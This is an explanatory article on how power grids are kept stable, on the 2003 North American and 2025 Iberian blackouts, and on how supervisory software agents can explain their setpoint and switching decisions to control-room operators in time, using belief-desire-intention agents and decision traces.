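# Explaining the Decisions of Supervisory Agents to Power-Grid Operators

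## What keeps a power grid stable, and what is left to its operators?

A power grid is a network of lines, cables and transformers that carries electricity from generators to the people and businesses that use it. Feedback controllers make most of the adjustments that keep it stable. A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a quantity, compares it with a target, called its setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference. Operators supervise these controllers from a control room and are responsible for running the network in real time. They work for a network company or, on a high-voltage grid, a transmission system operator. Since the 2000s engineers have also built supervisory agents, software that decides for itself when to change the controllers' setpoints, switch them or order other steps. An operator who shares a grid with such an agent is still responsible for what happens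 on it, and so needs to know what the agent did and why. How soon the operator needs that explanation, and in what terms, depends on what can go wrong in the grid and how fast.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

The large rotating generators in an interconnected grid all turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Lines and transformers store almost no energy, so generation must match consumption at every moment. If a power station fails, customers keep drawing power, and the missing energy comes from the spinning masses of the other generators, which slow down. This lowers the frequency, and the drop is larger in a small grid than in a large one. According to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability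 in North America, losing 1,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, lowers the frequency by 0.048 Hz in the eastern grid and by 0.148 Hz in the much smaller Texas grid.

The European Union's 2017 guideline on system operation sets the normal frequency band for continental Europe at 0.05 Hz either side of 50 Hz. After the largest sudden loss the grid is designed to withstand, frequency may briefly deviate by up to 0.8 Hz but must settle within 0.2 Hz, and the network companies have 15 minutes to correct the imbalance. Larger deviations can damage equipment and cause power stations and customers' installations to shut down automatically, according to *Swiss control power markets*, an overview by the Swiss transmission system operator Swissgrid. A power station that shuts down at low frequency worsens the shortage that caused the frequency to fall.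 As a last defence, relays disconnect preselected blocks of customers when frequency falls to a fixed value.

Frequency is the same across the whole grid, whereas voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from one substation to the next. Voltage depends largely on reactive power. In every cycle, alternating current builds up and takes down magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines, and electric fields around lines and cables. Reactive power is the power that flows back and forth to supply these fields. It does no net useful work, but it takes up capacity on the wires and is hard to send over long distances, so it has to come from nearby. Voltage falls where reactive power is short and rises where there is a surplus.

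A lightly loaded transmission line produces reactive power, which raises voltage, and a heavily loaded one absorbs it, which lowers voltage, as *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) explains in a review of control-room practice for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. High voltage is therefore mostly a problem when demand is low. It degrades the insulation in motors and transformers. Above 110% of the nominal value this happens rapidly, and a small further surge can then ruin a transformer immediately. Overvoltage also contributed to the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

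Low voltage occurs under heavy load. Most customers notice little beyond dimmer lamps, but data centres and chip factories can be badly affected. The greater danger is voltage collapse. Heavily loaded lines absorb more reactive power than nearby generators can supply, and capacitors, a common remedy, supply less of it as the voltage drops. Voltage can then keep falling until part or all of the grid loses power. The permitted range on continental Europe's 400-kilovolt network is 360 to 420 kilovolts.

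Heat limits how much current a power line can carry. Current warms the conductor, which expands and sags, and if the line touches a tree it short-circuits. Three lines that touched trees within a short time set off the August 2003 blackout in North America. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment, but the power it was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too, in what engineers call a cascade. Hot weather makes a cascade more likely because air conditioning raises demand while lines and transformers can safely carry less.

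### The layers of control

Several layers of control keep these quantities in range, each acting more slowly and covering more of the grid than the one before. The reserve times are those used in Europe.

| Layer | What it responds to | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Short circuits, dangerous overloads | Milliseconds for faults | Relays and circuit breakers |
| Voltage regulators and power-system stabilisers | Voltage off target, generators swinging against each other | Under a second to several seconds | Controllers at the generator |
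| Governors | Frequency off target | Seconds, in full within 30 seconds | Controllers at the generator |
| Automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR) | Imbalance in a network company's area | Within 5 minutes | A central controller |
| Manual frequency restoration reserve (mFRR) | Imbalance that lasts | Within 12.5 minutes | The operator |
| Switching and redispatch | A limit broken or about to break | Minutes to hours | The operator |

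A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals the circuit breakers to open when it detects a fault. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* reports that a relay at one end of an American line operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault was over in about 24 milliseconds. This equipment is unusually fast, and the breaker's movement took nearly all of that time. The decision is too fast for a person to take part in, but people choose the settings in advance, and a relay set too sensitively would open a line that is heavily loaded but has no fault. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) therefore requires American owners to set relays so that they detect every fault without interfering with operators' ability to protect the system.

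A voltage regulator adjusts the current in a generator's field winding to hold the voltage at its setpoint. A power-system stabiliser adds a correction to damp slow oscillations, in which generators in one region swing against those in another. NERC and the western grid's reliability body, WECC, consider stabilisers important to keeping that grid together. Engineers tune both devices on simplified models that hold near one operating condition. Ilic (2022) argues in *Modeling and control of multi-energy dynamical systems* that such tuning does not guarantee stability over a broad range of conditions. If so, something slower has to keep the grid within the range where these fast controllers work well.

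### A fall of 0.1 Hz, worked through

A governor is the feedback controller that raises a generator's mechanical power when its speed falls and lowers it when its speed rises. Its sensitivity is measured by its droop, the percentage change in frequency that would move the generator from zero to full output. On a 50 Hz grid, a 5% droop corresponds to a change of 2.5 Hz.

Suppose a 1,000 MW generator is running at 700 MW when a power station elsewhere fails and frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. The extra output is the fall as a fraction of 50 Hz, divided by the droop and multiplied by the generator's rating:

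(0.1 / 50) / 0.05 × 1,000 MW = 40 MW

Within seconds the generator is producing 740 MW. Other generators with working governors and spare capacity also raise their output, by amounts that depend on their size and droop, and this stops the fall in frequency. The calculation doesn't account for generators already at full output, which can add nothing, or for the very small frequency deviations that real governors ignore.

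Governors alone do not bring frequency back to 50 Hz. The generator supplies the extra 40 MW only while frequency is 0.1 Hz too low. If frequency returned to 50 Hz with nothing else changed, the governor would reduce the generator's output to 700 MW and the shortage would reappear. So the grid settles at 49.9 Hz, with supply and demand balanced but frequency still below its target. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, notes that some of the batteries and flexible customers that help stop the fall in frequency can respond only for a short time. The grid should therefore not stay at 49.9 Hz for long.

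The next layer removes the frequency error by changing setpoints. A central controller at the network company calculates how far its area is out of balance and sends new power setpoints to the plants that provide aFRR. If it raises this generator's setpoint from 700 to 740 MW, the generator delivers 740 MW at exactly 50 Hz, without needing a frequency error to sustain the extra output. If it raises other plants' setpoints instead, frequency still recovers, the governor withdraws its 40 MW, and the generator has that margin free for the next failure. ENTSO-E (2015), the association of European transmission system operators, reported in a draft study that the time from new setpoint to full delivery ranged from 2 to 15 minutes across Europe. The common figure is now 5 minutes, according to Swissgrid's *TERRE, MARI and PICASSO* (2025).

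Frequency is the same in every area, so the central controller also has to work out which area is out of balance. It combines the error in the area's exchanges with its neighbours and a share of the frequency error. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, while frequency is 0.01 Hz too high. The area is 10 MW short on its exchanges, but it also has to help lower frequency by 50 MW for every 0.1 Hz, which offsets 5 MW of the shortfall. The area should therefore generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is high.

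If the imbalance persists, mFRR takes over from the automatic reserve. At Swissgrid, control-centre staff request it manually. This frees the automatic reserve to respond to further imbalances, as the automatic reserve had earlier freed the governors.

A line can be overloaded even when its area is in balance. The operator can relieve it by switching, which means opening or closing a line so that power takes other paths, or by redispatch, which means having one generator reduce its output and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, increase its output. Such steps, which remove violations of grid limits, are called remedial actions.

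### In the control room

Bose, Podmore and Spanel recount that control centres had switched to computers by the 1960s, and that in the 1970s the computers became powerful enough to run state estimation and contingency analysis. Operators still depend on both.

Even in a small or medium-sized control room, thousands of measurements arrive from the field every few seconds, together with alarms. Some readings are wrong or missing. State estimation fits a model of the grid to all the readings and gives the most plausible set of voltages and flows. Starting from that estimate, contingency analysis removes lines, transformers and generators from the model one at a time and recomputes the flows after each removal. The aim is N-1 security, meaning that the grid stays within limits after the loss of any single element. For the western North American grid, one run covers more than 9,000 possible failures,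 including some credible double failures. NERC requires an assessment every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most companies do one every 5 minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the calculation fails.

In an example on a model grid used for training, one of three parallel lines between Seattle and Renton is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. Nothing is overloaded, but if either line failed, the last one would have to carry both loads. An operator can estimate that load at 140% of the line's limit by adding the two figures, and the program calculates 134.8%. That overload would trip the line and could start a cascade, so the operator acts before either line fails. In European terminology, the grid is in the alert state if the available remedial actions could not cope with such a failure, and in the emergency state once a limit is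 exceeded.

Operators first try the free remedies, which are switching capacitors, reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) and lines, and changing the setpoints of voltage regulators. They then turn to remedies that cost money: redispatch, starting up generators, and curtailing wind or solar power. They disconnect customers only as a last resort. Experienced operators tend to pick a remedy that has worked before, check it mentally or in a study program, and consider another only if it falls short, whereas an optimisation program would compare many options at once.

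Operators also have to know what the programs leave out. Contingency analysis computes the state the grid would settle into after a failure, assuming it stays stable on the way there. It generally does not model further failures that the first one could cause. Sometimes the calculation finds no solution, which can mean either an error in the model or a real voltage collapse. The operator will usually call an engineer to find out which.

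Operators exercise much of their control by telephone, giving orders to field crews and other control centres. The recipient repeats each order back before carrying it out. PNNL researchers who studied transcripts and interviews from a blackout concluded that operators would have reason to call each other even if every control room had complete data, because they need to know what their colleagues are doing as well as what state the equipment is in.

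Anderson and colleagues, drawing on NERC's account, describe a June 2022 storm in Ohio that shows how much operators can depend on talking to one another. Before the storm arrived, the regional coordinator cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages to strengthen the grid. Winds of 80 to 90 miles an hour then took out more than 40 lines during a heatwave. Operators studied what would happen if several parts of the grid failed at once, and ordered 500 MW of customer load disconnected to prevent a cascading failure. They talked continuously by phone to check equipment ratings and work out at which substations disconnecting customers would most relieve the lines.

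### Between the controllers and the operator

Roughly speaking, operators make the decisions that can wait a few minutes. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, gives typical times for decisions based on fast, time-stamped measurements: under half a second for direct automatic action, under a minute for automatic changes to generation, and 5 to 15 minutes for guidance to an operator. The last range includes choosing which line to switch, where to redispatch, how much manual reserve to call and when to cut off customers as a precaution. Anderson and colleagues found that people still take most of the control actions in American control rooms.

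Operators' workload is growing. Marot, Kelly and colleagues point to weather-dependent generation, new links to neighbouring grids, additional markets and increasing volumes of data, and they think control-centre tools have so far changed only incrementally. Supervisory agents are one proposed way to help operators manage this workload.

In this field, an agent is software that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. A supervisory agent observes the grid and decides for itself how to act. It can adjust, switch or coordinate feedback controllers, or order remedial actions. Swissgrid's autopilot is an example. If an agent has learned by trial and error in a simulator, the rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy, and is often a neural network. An agent can work in advisory mode, where it recommends actions for the operator to take, or in autonomous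 mode, where it acts while the operator watches.

The boundary between supervisory agents and ordinary automation is blurry. The central controller behind aFRR also changes the setpoints of other controllers, but it uses one fixed formula to regulate one quantity, and an operator can check its output with a short sum like the one above. A supervisory agent chooses among different kinds of action and may trade one limit against another. If voltage is low at a substation, it might raise the setpoint of a nearby generator's voltage regulator, connect a capacitor, or redispatch to relieve a distant line that is absorbing too much reactive power. The regulator still makes the fast adjustments that hold the voltage, but the agent makes the choice that an operator would otherwise have made and passed on by telephone. In autonomous mode, operators may first learn of that choice when they see that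 a setpoint has already changed.

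## Why do operators need to know at once why an agent acted?

Suppose an operator notices that the voltage setpoint of a power station has gone up from 400 to 408 kilovolts, and nobody in the control room ordered the change. A supervisory agent may have raised it because voltage is falling at a nearby substation, but a faulty data link or an engineer at the power station could also have changed it. What the operator should do next depends on the cause and, if the agent made the change, on what it was trying to achieve.

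Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, argue that actions to stabilise a grid must convince operators, so that they respond appropriately, and that investigators must be able to find out how any damage occurred. They have in mind an agent that controls frequency and voltage in emergencies, when people react too slowly and existing rule-based systems are too inflexible. Their short workshop paper doesn't test the argument on operators, and the study they planned concerned solar panels and batteries in a single building. The word "convince" also covers several needs with different deadlines, some of which call for a reason and others only for a fact.

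### Whether to let an action stand

In advisory mode the operator reads the agent's case before anything happens, but in autonomous mode the operator can only leave the action in place or undo it. To judge a raised voltage setpoint, for example, the operator needs to know which problem the agent was responding to and what it gave up in return. A generator that supplies more reactive power has less in reserve for the next line failure. If a field crew has just phoned to say that a nearby line will be back in ten minutes, information the agent may not have, the operator may prefer to keep the reserve and accept low voltage until then. A stated reason lets the operator spot what the agent left out, which a record of the new setpoint alone does not.

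This is a good argument for giving reasons at once, at least while undoing the action would still help. It also shows that an explanation should make a bad action easier to reject, rather than aim to convince the operator. An explanation that persuades an operator to accept a bad action does more harm than no explanation. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, warn that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise.

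### An agent's action or a fault?

On a control-room display, a line opened by an agent can look the same as one opened by a relay. Closing the line again may send current back into a fault if a relay opened it after detecting a short circuit, or bring back an overload if an agent opened it to move power elsewhere. The operator therefore has to know immediately who or what opened the line, though the agent's reasons can follow a little later.

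The blackout of 14 August 2003, in which no AI agent played a part, shows what can happen when operators lose track of such basic facts. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a network company in Ohio, stalled at 14:14 while processing an alarm. New alarms stopped arriving, and the operators kept assuming that no alarms meant no trouble. The server running the program failed at 14:41. Its functions, including the stalled program, moved to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

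Meanwhile the grid was losing lines to overgrown trees. The first of three 345-kilovolt lines disconnected at 15:05:41 while carrying only 44% of its rated load. The second followed at 15:32:03 and the third at 15:41:35. At 15:42 an operator finally told the technicians about the alarms. Another major line overloaded and disconnected at 16:05:57, and after that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the equipment in place, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that an investigator, Silverstein, told reporters the trouble would have stayed local if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio.

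FirstEnergy's operators did receive warnings by telephone. The neighbouring company AEP told one operator that one of the lines had opened and reclosed at 14:27, but his own tools showed no such event, and he dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The regional coordinator's computers also registered the open circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up separately which line a breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

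NERC traced the causes to decisions by people and organisations rather than to the software or the trees. For example, FirstEnergy had no way to detect that its alarms had failed and did not run effective contingency analysis at regular intervals. The case is strong evidence that operators need to know at once what has changed, but weaker evidence that they need to know why an automated system made a choice, because the operators in Ohio lacked information about the state of their own lines.

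If an agent sends messages only when it acts, the operator cannot tell whether a silent agent has no reason to act or has stopped working. A regular message confirming that the agent is running, with the time of the measurements it last used, would remove that doubt. When the grid is close to a limit, a brief explanation of why the agent has not acted would also remove it.

### Orders that work against the agent

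In the power station example, the operator sees 408 kilovolts where the day's plan calls for 400 and orders the station to go back to 400. Voltage at the substation falls again, so the agent connects a capacitor. Later the operator finds an unplanned capacitor in service and disconnects it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they wear out equipment and leave the substation no better off.

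To avoid this, the operator needs to know the agent's goal and how long the agent will pursue it. A message such as "holding the substation above 390 kilovolts until the evening peak has passed" would be enough. It also lets the operator predict that if voltage falls further, the agent will probably use whatever other source of reactive power it has nearby. The main advantage of a reason over a log of completed actions is that the operator can make such predictions even for situations that nobody described beforehand. This advantage disappears if the stated goal is not the one that governs the agent's choices.

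People can also work at cross purposes without any agent. No AI agent caused the blackout of 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes shortly after noon in which power and voltage oscillated. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so the operators had disconnected some of the reactors that absorb reactive power, and they needed those reactors minutes later.

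Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When about 500 MW of large plants reduced output shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised voltage further. Protective devices then began to disconnect generators because voltage was too high. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised voltage and caused the next disconnection. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Power Magazine and, for the final moment, the trade publication Digital Substation.

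| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many substations |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
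| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time because they switched reactors manually and each operation took time. According to pv magazine's account of the final report, they also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying. Neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies could observe most small rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as voltage rose.

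The American research institute EPRI examined the control room more closely in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Its criticisms of the grid operator call for some caution, because Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the work, and EPRI relied on interim findings from October 2025. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Within one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed the voltage setpoint of a direct-current link twice. Contingency analysis runs only every few minutes, so after a burst of switching its latest results no longer match the grid, which may be at high risk without the operator knowing.

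Supervisory agents could make this problem worse, because they can switch equipment faster than people. An operator who reads "no violations" needs to know whether the program produced that result before or after the agent's last action. An agent's message should therefore come with a fresh security calculation, or at least a warning that the previous one is out of date.

The operators of the Spanish grid knew what they had switched and why, but they lacked some important measurements and, at the end, time. The blackout therefore does not show that better explanations would have saved the grid. Knowing about a problem helps operators only if they also have the means and the permission to act on it. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, the Spanish operators discussed the shortage of generators able to control voltage in the south, and they cited the market's ranking of power stations by price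 as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear whether they thought they had the authority to override that ranking. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, and the Spanish transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, maintains that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

### Taking over when the agent fails

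Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who control a process by hand build this understanding as they work. When automation does the work, they can lose it while everything appears to be going well.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever could not be automated. That usually includes supervising the automation and taking over when it fails. By then something unusual has normally gone wrong, so the person needs more skill than in ordinary operation but has had less practice. Marot and colleagues, who work at the French transmission system operator RTE, apply this argument to grid control rooms. Operators there know their own area of the grid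 in depth, and they could lose this expertise if a machine did most of the problem-solving. The paper proposes a design for an assistant and draws on research in other fields, but it does not measure any loss of skill among grid operators.

Bainbridge also observed that good automatic control can hide a developing failure. In the example, the agent might raise the power station's setpoint a little at a time over a hot afternoon. Voltage at the substation stays close to normal, so the operator has no reason to look at it. But the generator is using up its reactive reserve. When it reaches its limit, voltage starts to fall and the agent has no reserve left to correct it. The operator then has to take over a grid that looked healthy a few minutes earlier.

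At that point, the operator needs to know what the agent has been compensating for, how much reserve is left and which remedies it has already tried. An explanation of the agent's last action would be little help. It would be much better if the operator had followed all this during the afternoon. Here, "at once" means keeping a short account continuously up to date, so that an operator who has to take over does not first have to reconstruct the past hour.

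FirstEnergy's control room illustrates how awkward a late handover can be. By the time operators and technicians discussed the dead alarms at 15:42, three important lines were out. A full system restart would have revived the alarms, but the operators decided against it because they thought the grid was in a precarious state and feared having even fewer tools during the restart.

Explanations cannot make up for lost practice. Marot and colleagues recommend that operators train regularly and solve problems manually so that they keep developing their own skills. An operator who has never dealt with falling voltage by hand may understand the agent's explanation and still not know what to do.

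### Answering for the result and investigating damage

Operators have to answer questions about their grid while events are still unfolding. On the day of the 2003 blackout, AEP phoned FirstEnergy three times between 14:35 and 15:45 to ask whether it knew why a shared line had disconnected. If an agent had opened that line, the operator would have needed to know why during the call, because the neighbour's next decision might have depended on the answer. Managers, regulators and others who want an explanation can usually wait days or weeks. Laws and grid rules add further duties.

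An explanation makes it possible to answer for an agent's action, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. If an agent acts in half a second, the operator on duty has no chance to stop it, however clearly the action is explained afterwards. Much of the responsibility then falls on the people who chose the agent, tested it and allowed it to act alone. NERC's treatment of the 2003 blackout supports this view. Investigators would not accept the alarm processor's failure as a cause, so they are unlikely to accept an agent's decision as one.

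Investigators can wait for an explanation as long as the data behind it are recorded at the time. After the 2025 blackout, ENTSO-E's panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because the owners had no fault recordings. It also struggled to put events in order, because many happened almost together and not all the clocks were synchronised closely enough. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes both admissions. The panel has since recommended that grid companies and power producers practise delivering standardised records within 24 hours of a major event.

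A supervisory agent's records would have to include the measurements it received, the version of the software that was running, the action it chose and the exact time. An engineer could then rerun the decision and test any explanation against it. Without the original inputs, an explanation written the next day may sound sensible but be impossible to check.

### When control is faster than reading

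Relays and voltage regulators act faster than anyone could read an explanation. Engineers rely on them because they have tested them and seen them work. If an agent acts that fast, the operator cannot read an explanation before consenting to the action, and one could argue that network companies should spend their effort on proving that the agent performs well. Butt and Schäfer partly accept the premise about speed, since they want agents to act in emergencies because people are too slow.

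Evidence from voltage control supports this view. In Sweden in 2022, a transformer fault lasted seven seconds, and automatic controllers switched 35 capacitors and reactors in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. Operators did not need a reason for each operation as it happened, and a message for every one might have done harm by filling the screen when they had to concentrate on something else. ENTSO-E's panel now recommends automatic control of reactors, which can also be done by a simple device that responds to local voltage, without AI.

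The objection is right about consent at the moment of action, but it overlooks the consent that operators and engineers give earlier, when they decide whether to switch an agent on and what it may do by itself. An explanation at that stage describes the conditions under which the agent will act, the equipment it may use and the situations it cannot handle, and operators can study it for weeks if necessary. Good test results are also essential, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to test. In 2025 the Spanish and Portuguese schemes for disconnecting customers worked exactly as designed, according to Power Magazine. Engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation and falling frequency, and the schemes could not stop a cascade that high voltage had set off. A test against falling frequency would not have revealed this gap, but a plain statement of what the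 schemes responded to could have, if somebody had asked what would happen when voltage rose instead.

During an event, the operator needs the explanation to decide what to do next. It can be very short, covering what the agent did, what it is trying to achieve, what it will probably do next and how much room it has left to act. An agent that switches 35 devices in seven seconds should send one such message for all of them. Afterwards, engineers need the full account, including the recorded inputs and the alternatives the agent had, to correct its rules or retrain it.

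Whether an agent may act within a second must depend mainly on its proven performance. Explanations matter more over the following minutes, because the operator is again giving orders on a grid that the agent has changed.

### A time budget

Whether an explanation can arrive in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the operator has to approve an action before it happens, then

time left = time to the limit − (computing + reading + deciding + switching)

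The time to the limit runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point where the remedy would come too late. Suppose computing (choosing an action and producing its explanation) takes the software 10 seconds, reading takes 15, deciding 30 and switching 60. These assumed and fairly optimistic figures add up to 115 seconds.

The two blackouts and a smaller incident show how much the answer varies. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in the area fell unexpectedly and other lines began to overload, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Part of the grid then separated from the rest and collapsed.

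| Event | Start and end of the available time | Time to the limit | Time left after 115 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Loss of the third line to loss of the next major line | 24 min 22 s | 22 min 27 s |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Loss of the first line to growing overloads | About 2 min | About 5 s |
| Spain, 2025 | Start of the voltage rise to the first large disconnection | 57 s | 58 s too late |

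In Ohio, operators had time for a long explanation and a discussion of it. Even if they had taken ten minutes to decide whether to cut off customers, almost 13 minutes would have remained. In the Czech case, operators had time only for a remedy they had already prepared. In Spain, deciding and switching would together have taken 90 seconds, but only 57 were available. A procedure that waited for the operator's approval would therefore have been too slow, even if the explanation had taken no time to compute or read.

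Whether the Spanish operators had time to use an explanation depends on when we start counting. Ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the start of the voltage rise, long enough to read a warning about disconnected reactors and reconnect some of them. But voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, and calculations that morning had shown the system to be N-1 secure, according to Digital Substation. A warning would have had to explain why a grid that looked acceptable was in danger. That explanation is easy to write with hindsight, but it is much less clear that any tool could have produced it at 12:22.

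In autonomous mode the agent has already acted, so the deadline becomes the point at which undoing the action would no longer help. Suppose that at the higher setpoint the power station will exhaust its reactive reserve in six minutes, and that reversing the agent's decision takes as long as the switching in the earlier example. If the explanation takes 10 seconds to compute, the operator finishes after 115 seconds, with just over four minutes to spare. If it takes five minutes, the operator finishes after 405 seconds, which is 45 seconds too late. The agent could avoid this by sending its goal and the station's remaining reserve immediately, then adding the detailed analysis when it is ready.

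## How does an agent supervise feedback controllers, and how can it give its reasons?

A supervisory agent can report its goal within seconds only if its software stores the goal in a form people can read. Ordinary control software does not; a voltage regulator, for example, follows equations that contain no statement of its purpose. Engineers can add decision-making by building a tree of possible situations, with a suitable feedback controller at the end of each branch. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (2010) that such trees take a long time to program, are prone to errors and repeat the same code for situations that differ only slightly. A neural network can replace the tree, but then it is hard to tell why the system acts as it does.

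Their alternative leaves the feedback controllers as they are and puts a rational agent above them. A rational agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which people can read out as its reasons. The group, from the universities of Liverpool and Southampton, built theirs for satellites, though other engineers had already built agents for power networks. Controlling a satellite has a lot in common with controlling a grid. A satellite holds its orbit with feedback controllers that correct small errors, but it needs a different kind of decision when a fuel line bursts.

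### From measurement to decision and back

The satellite design has four parts, called engines. The physical engine contains the feedback controllers and the equipment they drive. The reasoning engine is the rational agent. The abstraction engine sits between them and translates measurements into facts for the agent and the agent's choices into commands for the equipment. The continuous engine does heavier calculations on request, such as working out a path back to the right orbit.

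*Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, includes the code for a satellite in geostationary orbit, with its response to a burst fuel line. The physical engine sends the current, voltage and fuel pressure of each thruster. A pressure of 65.3 requires no decision. Once the pressure falls below 1, the abstraction engine records that the thruster is broken, and the reasoning engine receives only that fact. Its two rules are to change to the second fuel line if the thruster is on its first, and to change to a spare thruster if it is already on its second. The abstraction engine then turns "change fuel line" into settings for individual valves.

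The agent can also replace a feedback controller. If the satellite drifts too far from its position, the agent requests a new controller to steer it back, then returns to the ordinary position-keeping controller once the satellite is back. A milder kind of supervision changes only a controller's gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. Johansson's *Hybrid Control Systems* explains gain scheduling, in which engineers design controllers for a few operating conditions and a supervisor picks the one designed for the condition closest to the present state.

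On a grid, the agent could give a voltage regulator a new setpoint, change the gains of a power-system stabiliser after a line is lost, or switch to a different controller. If the agent stops, the regulator keeps the last setpoint it received.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The satellite agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The words come from psychology, but here they refer to data the program stores. A belief is a statement the program treats as true, though it may be incomplete or wrong. A goal is a state of affairs the agent is meant to bring about. A plan is a recipe a programmer wrote in advance. An intention is a goal the agent is pursuing, together with the plan it has chosen.

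In Gwendolen, the language the group used, every plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists what the agent must believe before it may use the plan. The body lists the steps to carry out.

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Gwendolen runs such plans in a repeating cycle. The agent picks one of its intentions and collects the plans whose trigger and guard fit. It chooses one of these, by default the one the programmer listed first, and carries out the next step. Then it reads its sensors, adds new beliefs and removes outdated ones. Because each cycle advances only one intention by one step, the agent can start on a second problem before finishing the first.

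### A low-voltage case

Take again the power station whose setpoint rose from 400 to 408 kilovolts, and suppose that the capacitor at the nearby substation is out for maintenance. The numbers and rules here are invented. The abstraction layer adds the belief "voltage low" when the substation falls below 390 kilovolts and removes it above 392. It adds "station has reserve" when the power station can supply at least 50 more megavars, the unit of reactive power. The agent has three plans, in simplified notation:

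```
voltage_low     : (no condition)       ← adopt goal restore_voltage
restore_voltage : capacitor_available  ← connect_capacitor
restore_voltage : station_has_reserve  ← raise_setpoint
```

The programmer listed the capacitor first because connecting it doesn't use any of the generator's reserve. As the agent runs, it writes a trace, a log of the events that led to each action.

| Time | Event |
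|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | Substation reads 388 kV. Belief added: voltage low |
| 14:20:00 | Goal added: restore voltage |
| 14:20:01 | Capacitor plan ruled out: capacitor not available |
| 14:20:01 | Setpoint plan possible: station has 120 megavars in reserve |
| 14:20:01 | Setpoint plan selected |
| 14:20:02 | Action: station setpoint raised from 400 to 408 kV |
| 14:20:40 | Substation reads 393 kV. Belief removed: voltage low |

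When an operator asks "why this?" about the entry at 14:20:02, the method of Koeman and colleagues works backwards from that entry. The agent raised the setpoint because it had selected a plan that contains this step. It selected that plan because it had the goal of restoring voltage and believed that the station had reserve. The answer normally stops there, but the operator can click on any part of it to go further back, for instance to the reading of 388 kilovolts that led to the goal. A dictionary written for the application replaces code such as "station_has_reserve" with ordinary English.

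Finding this answer only requires searching a log, so it should take far less than the 10 seconds assumed for computing in the time budget above. Recording the log need not slow the agent much, because the log stores changes to beliefs, goals and plans instead of the complete state at every step. Koeman and colleagues built only a prototype, which they tried on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig. That program's developers thought the prototype's explanations would be useful to drone operators.

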